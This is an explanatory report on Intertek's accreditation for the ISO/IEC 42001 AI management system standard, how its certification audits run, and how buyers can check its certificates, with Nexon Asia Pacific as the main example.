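# Intertek's ISO/IEC 42001 certification: accreditation, audits and certificates

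## Intertek's accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing artificial intelligence (AI) within an organisation. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system (AIMS), meaning the policies, roles, processes and records by which an organisation governs the AI it develops, provides or uses. According to the scope text in iTeh Standards' *Information technology*, the standard applies to any organisation, regardless of size or type, that provides or uses products or services that include AI.

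The standard's requirements are set out in seven clauses. An organisation must define the scope of its management system and identify the parties with an interest in it (context), commit senior management to an AI policy and assign roles (leadership), assess risks and set objectives (planning), and supply people and resources (support). It must then put its plans and controls into effect (operation), check the results through internal audit and management review (performance evaluation), and correct what fails (improvement). Annex A adds 38 controls in nine areas, including data, the life cycle of AI systems, impact assessment, and dealings with suppliers and customers. An organisation does not have to adopt all 38. It compares them with the risks it has found and writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it applies, those it leaves out, and why.

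An auditor therefore examines how the organisation manages its AI, and a certificate is not an assessment of any individual model. Sartoretto (2025) makes the same distinction for Canada's accreditation body in *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*, explaining that the standard calls for policy, roles and risk controls rather than an assessment of a single tool.

Intertek is a testing, inspection and certification company. Intertek (2024) reports a network of more than 1,000 laboratories and offices in more than 100 countries. For ISO/IEC 42001, it acts as a certification body, which means it audits clients and issues their certificates.

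An accreditation body assesses certification bodies and confirms that they are competent and impartial for a named standard. The general rules are in ISO/IEC 17021-1, and ISO/IEC 42006 added rules for AI in 2025. The most relevant accreditation bodies here are JASANZ for Australia and New Zealand, UKAS for the United Kingdom, ANAB for the United States and RvA for the Netherlands. ISO/IEC 42001 does not require certifiers to have accreditation, so both accredited and unaccredited certificates exist.

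### Launch without accreditation, April 2024

On 24 April 2024, four months after ISO/IEC 42001 was published, Intertek announced that its Business Assurance arm would offer auditing and certification against the standard. In the announcement, Intertek presented the service as an addition to its information-security work and did not mention accreditation, which it first announced fifteen months later.

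On certificates issued during those fifteen months, Intertek could state that it had audited the client against ISO/IEC 42001 and found that the client's management system conformed. It could not claim that the finding was backed by JASANZ or any other accreditation body that had yet to approve it for this standard. Accreditation for another standard, such as ISO/IEC 27001 for information security, does not extend to ISO/IEC 42001. For most of this period, no certifier could have followed ISO/IEC 42006, which was not published until 2025.

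The holder of a certificate issued before Intertek was accredited had only Intertek's word that it was competent in a new field. Later accreditation does not change that, although it doesn't follow that the certificate is false or the audit was poor. A client with an early certificate should ask whether Intertek has since reissued it under accreditation, and what further audit work it did to support that.

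### JASANZ, July 2025

On 30 July 2025, Intertek (2025) announced that JASANZ had accredited it "to deliver certification services globally" to ISO/IEC 42001:2023. Australia and New Zealand set up JASANZ by treaty in 1991 (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Joint Accreditation System of Australia and New Zealand*). Intertek's announcement, issued from Boxborough, Massachusetts, identifies the accredited party only as "Intertek".

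In an undated news item, *Celebrating out first AI Management System Accreditation*, the accreditation body JASANZ identifies Intertek SAI Global as the first organisation accredited under its new AI Management System Scheme and calls this a "regional first". Intertek SAI Global makes the same claim on its website and was still making it in May 2026, in the company profile attached to a press release from Nexon (2026), an Australian technology provider.

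Intertek's accreditation is the best-supported part of its record, because JASANZ, which granted it, has confirmed it publicly. The claim that Intertek was "first" covers only JASANZ accreditation, not certifiers approved by other accreditation bodies. By September 2026, four bodies held JASANZ accreditation for the standard, according to techpartner.news' *A Good Certification Group becomes accredited body for AI management standard* (2026). The date of 30 July 2025 comes from a press release, and the accreditation may have been granted somewhat earlier. Anyone checking a certificate from mid-2025 can find the accreditation date in the JASANZ register.

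### The UKAS pilot and the current schedule

Meanwhile, Intertek was going through a separate assessment in Britain. UKAS ran a pilot programme to work out how to accredit certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001. It formed a technical advisory committee, hired specialists and carried out witnessed assessments in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and India. In a witnessed assessment, the accreditation body watches a certifier audit a real client.

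In September 2025 UKAS named Intertek Certification Ltd as one of seven certification bodies in a first tranche of applicants "nearing completion". The others were Alcumus ISOQAR, BSI Assurance UK, LRQA, NQA, Schellman and TÜV UK. Twelve more organisations were following in a second tranche. Being listed did not entitle Intertek to issue UKAS-accredited certificates for this standard. At least one of the seven finished the process soon afterwards. BSI (2025) announced its UKAS accreditation on 17 November 2025.

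UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026) for Intertek Certification Ltd, the public list of standards for which UKAS accredits the company, does not list ISO/IEC 42001 in either its summary or its detailed tables. The 29-page schedule covers standards including quality management (ISO 9001), environmental management (ISO 14001), information security (ISO/IEC 27001), business continuity (ISO 22301) and anti-bribery systems (ISO 37001). This version, Issue 097, is dated 30 October 2026, more than a year after the "nearing completion" notice, and was still the schedule on UKAS's website on 26 November 2026.

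The omission suggests that UKAS had not accredited the company for AI management systems by the end of October. UKAS schedules are detailed, so loose drafting is an unlikely explanation. This one limits the company's ISO 9001 accreditation in shipbuilding to commercial vessels, and it already includes the 2026 edition of ISO 14001.

The schedule lists what UKAS has granted and does not explain why ISO/IEC 42001 is absent. *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*, the UKAS project page, reported on 2 December 2026 that the pilot had concluded and that applications remained open through UKAS's ordinary operations team. The page does not mention Intertek. An application can stall, lapse, change hands within a group or take longer than expected, and the public documents do not favour any of these explanations. Buyers can ask Intertek for the reason, but the schedule is enough to establish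 that on 30 October 2026 an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Intertek Certification Ltd did not have UKAS accreditation.

### ANAB

Intertek's accreditation status in the United States is less clear. ANAB runs an accreditation programme for the standard, and its *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems* sets out the requirements for joining, including ISO/IEC 42006. ANAB also publishes a list of certification bodies that have applied for accreditation. On 29 September 2026, Intertek was not among the four applicants listed for ISO/IEC 42001, which were ARES International Certification, CBIZ Security & Compliance, ControlCase Assessments and TÜV SÜD America.

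Intertek could be absent from the list because ANAB has already accredited it or because it never applied, since the list gives notice only of pending applications and bodies leave it once accredited. Intertek's July 2025 announcement cites only JASANZ, but this is weak evidence at best that it lacks ANAB accreditation, because the announcement could not have covered later events. Whether an Intertek company holds ANAB accreditation for this standard therefore remains open, and can be checked in ANAB's directory of accredited certification bodies.

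### Why the company name matters

Many companies share the Intertek brand, but each accreditation belongs to one named organisation. The two records above show that JASANZ accredited Intertek SAI Global, while UKAS accredits Intertek Certification Ltd, of Derby, for many standards but not ISO/IEC 42001. A reader who sees "Intertek, accredited" in a brochure and then finds a UKAS schedule in Intertek's name could wrongly conclude that the UKAS accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001.

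Neither JASANZ's news item nor Intertek's announcements give the full legal name and number of the registered company behind "Intertek SAI Global". The register entry is the place to find them, and the certificate should match it.

Accreditation rules allow a certification body to use other companies, including sister companies, to sell or carry out audits on its behalf. The accredited body must control that work and take responsibility for it. The rules listed in APAC (2025), the association of accreditation bodies in the Asia-Pacific region, include a mandatory document on this subject. An Intertek office in Boston or Dubai could therefore deliver an audit under the JASANZ accreditation. The client should check before signing whether the audit will be covered by that accreditation, because the same office could also offer an unaccredited certificate. Intertek describes the service in general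 terms on its ISO 42001 page and names no accreditation body there.

The certifier's legal identity also matters for impartiality, because ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids a certification body, and any part of the same legal entity, from providing consultancy on management systems. Intertek markets a wider range of AI services under the name Intertek AI², including readiness assessments, governance frameworks and bias testing. In its July 2025 announcement and on its ISO 42001 page, Intertek states that Intertek Assurance does no consulting for management systems certification, and that any consulting by Intertek is separate from its testing and certification work. These are Intertek's own statements, so a client who has bought AI governance advice from one Intertek company and wants a certificate from another should ask how the certifier has dealt with the conflict of interest, and get the answer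 in writing.

### What "global" means

Accreditation bodies recognise one another's work through mutual recognition arrangements. Each signatory is evaluated by its peers and agrees to treat the others' accreditations as equivalent to its own. The aim is for a company to need only one certificate, whichever country its customers are in. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran the worldwide arrangement for management system certification until Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) took over on 1 January 2026. Global ACI's arrangement superseded the IAF's, as UKAS's *Transition to the Global ACI MRA Mark* explains.

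JASANZ's *Opening doors to global markets* confirms that JASANZ has signed the Global ACI arrangement, but a signature does not cover every standard for which the signatory accredits certifiers. IAF's *Scopes* defines the arrangement's levels. A main scope, such as management systems certification under ISO/IEC 17021-1, means that certificates are "equally reliable", because the certifiers all follow the same general rules. A sub-scope covers one particular standard and means that the certificates themselves are "equivalent".

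IAF's last list of sub-scopes includes ISO 9001, ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO 37001, but not ISO/IEC 42001. So when Intertek announced its "global" accreditation in July 2025, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could rely on worldwide recognition of the general rules, but no arrangement covered the AI standard itself. Global ACI may have added the standard since. However, ANAB's *International Recognition*, as it stood in August 2026, does not include ISO/IEC 42001 among the sub-scopes for which ANAB has worldwide recognition, even though ANAB accredits certifiers for it. This suggests that there was still no arrangement for the standard, though one signatory's list cannot prove that for all of them.

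The Asia-Pacific region has moved further. The regional body, APAC, has its own arrangement, which now includes AI management systems as a sub-scope. Its list of endorsed standards dated 20 September 2025 includes both ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 42006. JASANZ is a full signatory and reports that it has kept that status after a peer evaluation. Under the procedures in APAC (2026), an existing signatory has to apply for each extension to a new sub-scope, and APAC reviews the application. Signatories have to recognise one another only within the scopes that APAC has approved for them, so JASANZ's signatory status alone does not show that the region recognises its accreditations for AI management systems. APAC's register of members shows which sub-scopes JASANZ holds, and without that entry its recognition for this standard is unconfirmed.

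Intertek's announcement uses "global" to describe where it says it can certify clients under the JASANZ accreditation, which is anywhere in the world. Such coverage is not unusual. UKAS's schedule for Intertek Certification Ltd also covers certification in Britain "and in any other country" for the listed standards. "Global" does not mean that UKAS, ANAB or RvA has accredited Intertek for ISO/IEC 42001, or that customers and public buyers in Europe or America must accept the certificate. The difference will seldom matter to a company selling mainly in Australia and New Zealand, but it would matter a good deal to a British supplier whose customer's contract specifies UKAS accreditation.

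### How to check the accreditation

The public registers change, and a check takes a few minutes. Anyone choosing Intertek, or holding one of its certificates, can go through these steps:

1. Get the full legal name of the Intertek company that issues the certificate, and the name of the accreditation body it relies on. Both should be on the certificate or in the quotation. A quotation that says only "accredited" needs a follow-up question.
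2. Look the company up in that accreditation body's own register, by its legal name as well as by the brand. UKAS shows the organisations it has accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 on its browse-by-category page. For ANAB, use the directory of accredited bodies and not the list of applicants.
3. Open the schedule of accreditation and find ISO/IEC 42001:2023 in it. An entry for ISO/IEC 17021-1 or ISO/IEC 27001 is not enough. Note the issue date, any limits on sector or location, and whether the accreditation is active, suspended or withdrawn.
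4. Compare the date on which the accreditation body added ISO/IEC 42001 with the date of the certificate. If the certificate is older, ask Intertek whether it has reissued it under accreditation.
5. If the certificate has to count abroad, look up the accreditation body's sub-scopes. Global ACI has one page for the scopes of its arrangement and another for the accreditation bodies it recognises; IAJapan's *Global ACI MRA* points to both. For JASANZ, check APAC's register of members as well.
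6. Ask the customer or authority that will rely on the certificate which accreditation it accepts, preferably before the audit contract is signed.

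## How the audit runs, from application to recertification

An organisation seeking an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate first goes through a two-stage audit. In stage 1, the certifier reviews the design of the AI management system and the client's readiness. In stage 2, it tests whether the system works in practice. A certificate lasts three years, with surveillance audits in the first two years and a recertification audit in the third.

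Intertek's *Seven Steps to Certification* outlines the company's process for all management systems and includes nothing specific to AI. The details of the audit come from ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006, which set the rules for accredited certifiers. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, a checklist from India's accreditation body, reproduces the requirements of both standards clause by clause.

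Preparation usually takes longer than the audit. *What Is ISO/IEC 42001:2023?*, from Intertek Inform, the part of the group that sells standards, estimates that many organisations finish within twelve months. That time includes finding gaps in their existing practice, building the system and auditing it internally before the certifier arrives.

### Application and scope

Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the client must state in its application the scope it wants certified, its sites, processes and resources, its legal obligations, and any outsourced work that affects conformity. It must also disclose who, if anyone, has provided consultancy on the management system. The certifier checks that it has enough information, the right people and no unacceptable conflict of interest, then accepts the application or declines it with reasons. Intertek's published steps start after this, when the client has chosen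 Intertek and fixed an audit date, and Intertek assigns a lead auditor.

ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the certifier to check that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, and that the statement of applicability reflects this. Clients often depend on things outside the scope, such as a shared database or an outsourced business function, and their risk assessments must cover those connections.

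Some clients will not want to show an auditor their source code or raw data. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certifier to ask clients before the audit to report any relevant material they cannot make available because it is confidential or sensitive. The certifier then decides whether it can audit the system adequately without that material. If it can't, it must tell the client that the audit cannot take place until access has been arranged. The certifier and client also agree on safeguards for trade secrets and other protected information, and put them in the certification agreement.

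A client that withholds its code therefore doesn't automatically fail the audit. It might instead show test results, approvals and change records, if the certifier accepts them as sufficient evidence. A certificate doesn't prove that an auditor has read any code, so a buyer who cares about the code would need to ask what the auditors saw.

### Impartiality and Intertek AI²

The question about consultancy matters particularly at Intertek because it offers AI², which it describes as "advisory, assessment, and certification services". Its service table lists a gap analysis against ISO/IEC 42001, training courses and ISO/IEC 42001 certification in the same row. Intertek also guides clients on what to do about disparities found by its bias tests. It calls AI² a portfolio of "Consulting, Training, and Assurance solutions" on a web domain belonging to Intertek SAI Global, the company that JASANZ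 accredited.

ISO/IEC 42006 forbids a certifier from consulting for its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. Under the text published by ISO (2025), the certifier may not, for example, offer company-specific advice, recommend particular solutions for the client's AI systems, or carry out the client's internal audits under another name. It may teach generic public courses and do preparatory work whose sole purpose is to determine the scope and the client's readiness.

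The restrictions depend on which Intertek company gave the advice. The ban on consultancy in ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers the certifier's own legal entity and any company it controls. A sister company outside its control may offer consultancy, but the rules treat this as a significant threat to impartiality if the certifier then audits the same client. The certifier can address this threat by waiting at least two years after the consultancy ends before certifying the system. The standard calls this "a recognized mitigation", which leaves room for others, but the certifier would have to document how it had removed or reduced the threat. If the threat remained unacceptable, it could not certify the client.

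Intertek's July 2025 announcement and ISO 42001 page state that its consulting is separate from certification, and Intertek SAI Global's *Impartiality Statement* makes a general commitment to avoid and manage conflicts of interest. None of the three identifies the companies that deliver AI² advice or mentions a waiting period. Separation alone does not rule out a conflict of interest, because the two-year remedy is meant for consultancy by a separate but related body.

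ISO/IEC 17021-1 also forbids a certifier from marketing its work as linked with that of a management system consultancy. Intertek's announcement promoted the AI² services as helping businesses when "combined with" certification. That wording is hard to reconcile with the rule if any of those services amount to management system consultancy. Some may not, since a bias test that only reports results is very different from designing a client's risk process. The accreditation body would have to judge the actual services.

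Intertek sells an optional pre-assessment as a way to find problem areas and improve the chance of passing first time. Intertek SAI Global's *Steps to Certification* places it at the application step. For ISO/IEC 42001, the auditor may tell the client where it is not ready, but may not design the fix or use the pre-assessment to justify a shorter certification audit.

### The audit team

After accepting the application, the certifier works out what expertise the audit needs and appoints a team. Under ISO/IEC 42006, each auditor must have:

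- education or professional training equivalent to university level;
- at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI systems;
- at least 24 hours of training that included AI management system audits and audit management;
- at least ten audit days, or three full management system audits, within the last five years and under a more experienced auditor.

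The audits in the last item can be of other standards, such as ISO 9001. They must include at least one initial or recertification audit and one surveillance audit.

The audit team as a whole must be competent for the client's scope, though no single auditor has to know every area of AI. For example, a team auditing a medical imaging company needs to understand both image recognition and healthcare. The members of any team must collectively know all the controls in Annex A and be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed. Technical experts can fill gaps, but only under an auditor's direction.

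The team leader must also have taken part in every stage of at least three management system audits, supervised by someone who has conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Because few people could have met that condition when the standard was new, ISO/IEC 42006 lets ISO/IEC 27001 audits replace the three AI audits for up to two years after the year of publication. ISO published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025, so the concession ends no later than 31 December 2027. Until then, a team leader's qualifying audits may all have been in information security, so a client with complex AI has good reason to ask how many ISO/IEC 42001 audits the proposed leader has done.

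The certifier must name the auditors early enough for the client to object, and supply their background on request. If the objection is valid, the certifier changes the team. The client should also ask which company employs the auditors, because ISO/IEC 42006 prohibits outsourcing for ISO/IEC 42001, although certifiers can generally work through other companies. The certifier may still contract individual outside auditors and use branch offices under its control.

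### Audit time

The certifier calculates the length of the audit from rules in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42006. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, from an audit firm, gives these starting figures and attributes them to the standard:

| People in AI-related roles | AI producer (auditor days) | AI developer, provider or user (auditor days) | Several roles (auditor days) |
|---|---|---|---|
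| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 11–15 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| 16–25 | 7 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| 26–45 | 8.5 | 6 | 11.5 |
| 46–65 | 10 | 7 | 13 |
| 66–85 | 11 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 86–125 | 12 | 8 | 16 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 9 | 17.5 |

Sensiba describes a producer as responsible for the full life cycle of an AI product or service, from design to deployment. The headcount covers only people whose work affects the AI management system, including support staff and contractors. Part-time work counts as a fraction of a full-time post. A client that leaves out its contractors will get a low estimate and may face a longer audit later.

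An auditor day is one auditor working for one day, so two auditors can complete an audit of eight auditor days in four days. The certifier may divide the time among the team but may not reduce the calculated total by doing so. The total must include report writing, and the certifier schedules more time if it needs to evaluate corrections. Complexity, outsourcing, risk and the number of sites also affect the calculation.

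A client can combine the audit with one for another standard, such as ISO/IEC 27001. The evidence must still satisfy every requirement of ISO/IEC 42001, and the report must show the AI findings clearly.

### Stage 1

The client provides the documents that ISO/IEC 42001 requires, including its AI policy, risk assessment and statement of applicability. According to Intertek, the lead auditor checks that the management system's design conforms to the standard and suits the client's policy objectives. The auditor also looks at the scope, site conditions, and whether the client is planning and carrying out internal audits and management reviews.

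ISO/IEC 42006 requires a written report on stage 1, which the certifier reviews before deciding whether to proceed to stage 2. The report identifies any weakness that could become a nonconformity in stage 2, and the certifier tells the client what further records the auditors may need. Intertek gives clients a set period to address these concerns. If the concerns are serious, the certifier can postpone or cancel stage 2. If the management system changes significantly, the certifier may need to repeat some or all of stage 1.

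### Stage 2

In stage 2 the auditors look for evidence that the client does what it committed to in its documents. They interview staff, observe work and examine records. For example, if the client's policy requires an impact assessment before the release of a new AI system, an auditor could pick several recent releases, ask for each assessment, and question the person who approved it.

Intertek says this stage aims to confirm that the system meets all the requirements of the standard and that the client has implemented it effectively. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the auditors to check whether the client has identified the controls needed to address its risks and achieved its objectives for the system. The auditors work from samples and must say so at the closing meeting, so a clean result doesn't rule out a failure in a record they didn't check. The audit is not a check of legal compliance,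 although the auditors must know the laws that apply to AI.

Auditors can do some of the work remotely if the certifier has first analysed the risks, and the report must disclose any remote work. The team leader can change or end the audit if its objectives become unattainable or the evidence points to an immediate and significant danger. Otherwise, the client receives the findings at the closing meeting and later a written report with a recommendation on certification.

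### Nonconformities and their correction

The auditors record each nonconformity against a specific requirement, with the evidence for it. A major nonconformity affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, while a minor one does not. The auditors may not record either kind as an "opportunity for improvement". They also may not suggest the cause or the solution, because they would be advising a client whose work they have to judge.

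The client analyses the cause, corrects the problem and takes action to stop it from recurring. For a minor nonconformity, the certifier can grant certification once it has accepted the client's plan. For a major one, the certifier must also verify that the client has carried out the correction and corrective action. If it can't do so within six months of the last day of stage 2, it must conduct another stage 2 before recommending certification. Intertek tells clients only that they will have "a predetermined amount of time" to correct nonconformities, so a client should get the deadline in writing.

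If the client and the auditors disagree about a finding, the team leader records the dispute and refers it to the certifier.

### The certification decision

The auditors recommend whether to certify, but ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires someone other than the auditors to make the decision. At Intertek, a reviewer independently examines the audit, then grants certification, refuses it or changes its scope. Intertek's grounds for refusal include serious or persistent failure to meet the requirements, ineffective corrective action and unpaid fees.

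Under ISO/IEC 42006, the person who reviews an audit report needs the same kind of qualifications as the auditors, including experience with AI. Someone who only makes the final decision can have more general knowledge. In Intertek's description, the reviewer does both, so for an ISO/IEC 42001 audit that person would need the full technical background. A client who appeals is entitled to have the case handled by people who neither carried out the audit nor made the decision.

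### Surveillance and recertification

Intertek offers surveillance visits once or twice a year, depending on the client's preference and the standard. The rules require at least one each calendar year, except in recertification years, and the first must take place within twelve months of the certification decision. The client provides its latest internal audits and management reviews, evidence that it has fixed earlier nonconformities, and details of complaints and changes. Its contract must require it to report major changes without delay rather than wait for the visit.

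Surveillance audits need not cover the whole system. A positive conclusion from the team leader can keep the certificate in force without the independent decision that initial certification requires. If the leader finds a major nonconformity, competent people who did not carry out the audit must review the case.

The certifier must suspend a client that seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements, or refuses audits when they are due. The certification is invalid during the suspension, which should usually last no more than six months. If the client does not resolve the problem in the time allowed, the certifier withdraws the certification or removes the failing part from its scope.

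In the third year the auditors examine the whole system again and review its performance since the last full audit. They may repeat stage 1 if the organisation, its system or the law has changed significantly. The client has to correct any major nonconformity, and the certifier has to verify the correction, before the certificate expires.

### An example with dates

A hypothetical software company is an AI producer with 40 people in AI-related roles. By Sensiba's figures, the starting point for its audit time is 8.5 auditor days. Stage 2 ends on 15 January 2027, and the auditors report a major nonconformity because the company released one of its AI systems without the impact assessment that its own policy requires.

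The six-month limit runs from the last day of stage 2, so the certifier has until 15 July 2027 to verify the correction. The company carries out the assessment, changes its release procedure and sends the evidence in February. The certifier verifies it and grants certification on 1 March 2027. If the certifier had not verified the correction by 15 July, the company would have needed another stage 2.

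Later dates are counted from the decision, not the audit. The first surveillance audit must take place by 1 March 2028. Audits in February 2028 and February 2029 would satisfy both the twelve-month limit and the calendar-year rule.

The three-year cycle also starts on 1 March 2027, so the certificate expires on 1 March 2030, or on 28 February if the certifier counts the day of the decision as the first day. A recertification audit in late 2029 would leave some time for corrections. If the company is not recertified by the expiry date, its certification lapses, but the certifier can restore it within six months, by 1 September 2030, once the outstanding work is complete. After that date, the company would need at least a new stage 2 audit. The restored certificate cannot take effect before the new decision, and its expiry date still follows the old cycle, so the company would have a gap in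 its certification and less than three years on the new certificate.

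## Certificates Intertek has issued and how to check one

Only one organisation appears to have publicly announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Intertek. Nexon Asia Pacific (2026), an Australian IT services company, reported on 28 May 2026 that Intertek SAI Global had certified it. Intertek SAI Global's *Nexon Asia Pacific Becomes First Organisation Certified to ISO/IEC 42001:2023 AIMS* confirms the certification. In June 2026, Intertek SAI Global's *Latest News* listed no other client for the standard.

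Intertek may well have issued more certificates than this. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires a certifier to answer questions about a particular client, but not to publish a list, and clients don't have to announce their certification. Intertek companies in India, Europe or North America could have certified organisations that said nothing publicly or told only the local press.

In a case study published on 18 December 2025, Intertek (2025) reports that certification has "enabled businesses to demonstrate responsible AI practices", but does not name any of the businesses. Five months later, Intertek SAI Global described Nexon as the first organisation it had certified. If both statements are accurate, the businesses in the case study were probably clients of other Intertek companies or were still preparing for their audits.

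In its headline, Nexon claims only to be the first organisation in Australia and New Zealand certified "by Intertek SAI Global", so other certifiers could already have had clients there. In *Nexon earns ISO certification in AI governance and management*, the trade journalist Gliddon (2026) reported this as something Nexon "claimed".

### Reading the certificate field by field

Neither company's announcement reproduces the certificate, but an older Nexon certificate from the same certifier is public. In it, Intertek SAI Global (2023) certified Nexon's information security management under ISO/IEC 27001. It shows how the certifier fills in the fields, but it is not evidence about Nexon's AI. The table compares both with what the rules require, as NABCB reproduces them. The last three rows are an addition from ISO/IEC 42006, a second addition, and an optional item.

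| Field | AI announcements, 2026 | ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Client and sites | Nexon Asia Pacific; no sites | Nexon Asia Pacific Pty Ltd; six sites |
| Scope | Not given | Design, development and provision of business IT and communications services |
| Standard and edition | ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | ISO/IEC 27001:2013 |
| Effective date | Not given | Decision on 27 June 2023; issue on 5 July 2023 |
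| Expiry date | Not given | 10 July 2026 |
| Unique code | Not given | ITGOV40115 |
| Certifier | Intertek SAI Global | SAI Global Certification Services Pty. Ltd., Sydney |
| Version of the statement of applicability | Not given | Version 4.0, 17 May 2023 |
| Notice that the certificate does not authorise product labelling | Not given | Not required for this standard |
| Accreditation mark (optional) | Not shown; JASANZ appears only in the certifier's profile | "JAS-ANZ" appears in the template code |

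**Client and sites.** The 2023 certificate gives Nexon's full legal name and its main site in Sydney. An appendix lists all six sites, with a scope for each. A customer served from an unlisted office should ask whether the certificate covers it. The appendix has the placeholder "Company Name" where Nexon's name should be, so only the certificate number links the appendix to the main page.

The best public clue to what Nexon's AI certificate covers is an unsigned iTnews feature, *Nexon Asia Pacific builds customer trust with certification to international AI standard*. In it, Nexon's chief customer services officer, Saba Maroun, describes an audited framework for the AI-enabled solutions that Nexon "uses internally". The feature mentions ServiceNow, Genesys and Microsoft as platforms in which Nexon has invested. From that description, the certificate might cover AI in Nexon's own service desk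 but not an AI system that Nexon builds for a customer. Nexon's press release refers more broadly to its "operations and service delivery". Only the wording on the certificate can confirm the scope.

Readers can't assume that the scope of one certificate applies to another. The 2023 certificate lists cloud infrastructure, security and business continuity among Nexon's services, while Intertek SAI Global described the scope of Nexon's health and safety certificate in a short phrase about IT solutions and support.

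**Statement of applicability.** An organisation can change its choice of controls after the audit. The certificate gives the version number of the statement that the auditors assessed, so a customer who obtains the statement can check that it is the same version. Nexon has not announced the version or the controls it left out.

The 2023 certificate shows an initial certification date of 11 July 2017 and expires nine years later, at the end of a third three-year cycle. An early initial date doesn't prove unbroken certification, because a certifier may keep it after a lapse if the certificate also shows the previous cycle's expiry date, the recertification audit date, and the current cycle's start and end dates. For Nexon's AI certificate, the certification decision must have come by 28 May 2026, so the first surveillance audit is due no later than 28 May 2027.

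SAI Global Certification Services Pty. Ltd. issued the 2023 certificate under the Intertek SAI Global brand. It is also the company most likely to have issued the AI certificate, but the issuer's name on that certificate must match the one in JASANZ's register.

Nexon may use the "5 Ticks StandardsMark", which is Intertek SAI Global's own certification mark and not evidence of accreditation. Intertek SAI Global probably issued Nexon's certificate under its JASANZ accreditation, but neither announcement states this.

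In its press release, Nexon also quotes a consultant from a separate company, Requal Management Solutions, but doesn't explain Requal's role. If Requal helped Nexon build the management system, that would be consistent with the ban on certifiers advising their own clients. A customer concerned about impartiality could ask Nexon who built the system.

In the small print on the 2023 document, Intertek SAI Global accepts no liability to anyone except its client. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from LRQA, a rival certifier, has a similar disclaimer (LRQA, 2025). A customer who wants protection if a supplier's AI fails therefore needs it in the contract with the supplier.

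### How to verify a certificate

A PDF shows what the certifier decided on a particular day. To find out whether the certificate is genuine and still in force, a reader needs records that the client does not control:

1. **Get the whole document from the client.** Ask for every appendix, and compare the client's legal name, sites and scope with the service you are buying. This will expose a poor match, but not a forgery or a suspension.
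2. **Check with Intertek.** The 2023 certificate offers validation by email or by scanning a code, and a later ISO/IEC 27001 certificate from Intertek SAI Global for Commtel Network Solutions offers the same. Intertek's client directory is another route. Take the contact details from Intertek's website, since a forger could print a false address or code. If the directory has no entry, ask in writing. On request, the certifier must give the certificate's status and the client's name, standard, scope, city and country, although a client can have some details restricted in exceptional cases, for example for security. Intertek's answer can confirm that it issued the certificate, but it is not independent evidence of accreditation.
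3. **Search the accreditation body's register.** For a certificate from Intertek SAI Global, that means JASANZ. The register is independent of Intertek, but it won't help with a certificate issued outside the accreditation. A new certificate may not have reached it yet, and a client may appear under a different legal name.
4. **Search the international database.** The IAF set up IAF CertSearch for accredited management system certificates from many certifiers and countries. It is useful when the issuer is unclear. It depends on data from certifiers, so a recent or unaccredited certificate may be missing.

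A missing entry therefore does not prove fraud, but it is worth asking about. If Intertek confirms a certificate that is not in JASANZ's register, the reader can ask Intertek whether it issued the certificate under accreditation and, if so, when it sent JASANZ the details.

### Common faults

Buyers are probably most often misled when a certificate's scope is narrower than the announcement suggests. LRQA's certificate for ANS Group, a British technology company, covers the company's management system for its role as a user of third-party AI, so it would not support a claim about AI that ANS develops itself. DNV, another certifier, linked its certificate for the phone maker HONOR to five applications on HONOR's own operating system. Both scopes are legitimate, but readers would not learn these limits from a headline with only the company's name and "ISO/IEC 42001".

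Other announcements describe the certificate's scope but don't name the certifier. The law firm MinterEllison (2026) listed legal research, document review and advisory work among the uses of AI that its certificate covers, but named neither the certifier nor an accreditation body. It stated only that the audit followed ISO/IEC 17021-1, which an unaccredited certifier can also say of its own audits. Without those names, nobody could look up the certificate with confidence.

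A certificate without an accreditation mark needs a similar follow-up. ISO/IEC 17021-1 permits the mark but does not require it, so a certificate without one may still be accredited. A mark isn't proof of accreditation for AI either, because someone could have copied it or the accreditation might not cover AI. BSI has warned of a "wild west" in AI auditing, though while promoting its own new accreditation.

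Package names can also cause confusion. In October 2025 Intertek SAI Global launched a "Data Trust Tricertification", which combines data protection, privacy and AI governance. Anyone shown that name should ask for the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate itself and read its scope and dates.

Old certificates also stay online. Nexon's health and safety certificate expired on 1 August 2024, but a copy was still on another company's website in April 2026. Nexon's 2023 information security certificate has also expired. Nexon may have renewed both, so an old copy doesn't show that certification lapsed, but a search engine can lead a buyer to an out-of-date certificate.

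Suspension is harder to spot because the expiry date on the PDF stays the same. A certificate with a 2029 expiry date could be suspended today, so a buyer needs to check its status with Intertek or in a current register. For a long contract, the buyer can repeat the check each year and require the supplier to report any suspension, withdrawal or reduction in scope.

### What the certificate attests

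An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests that an organisation's AI management system met the standard within a stated scope, based on the evidence the auditors sampled. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certificate to include a notice that it does not authorise labelling products, processes or services. A certificate older than ISO/IEC 42006 may lack this notice, but the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1 already prohibit clients from putting a management system mark on a product or its packaging, or implying that the certifier has approved a product or service.

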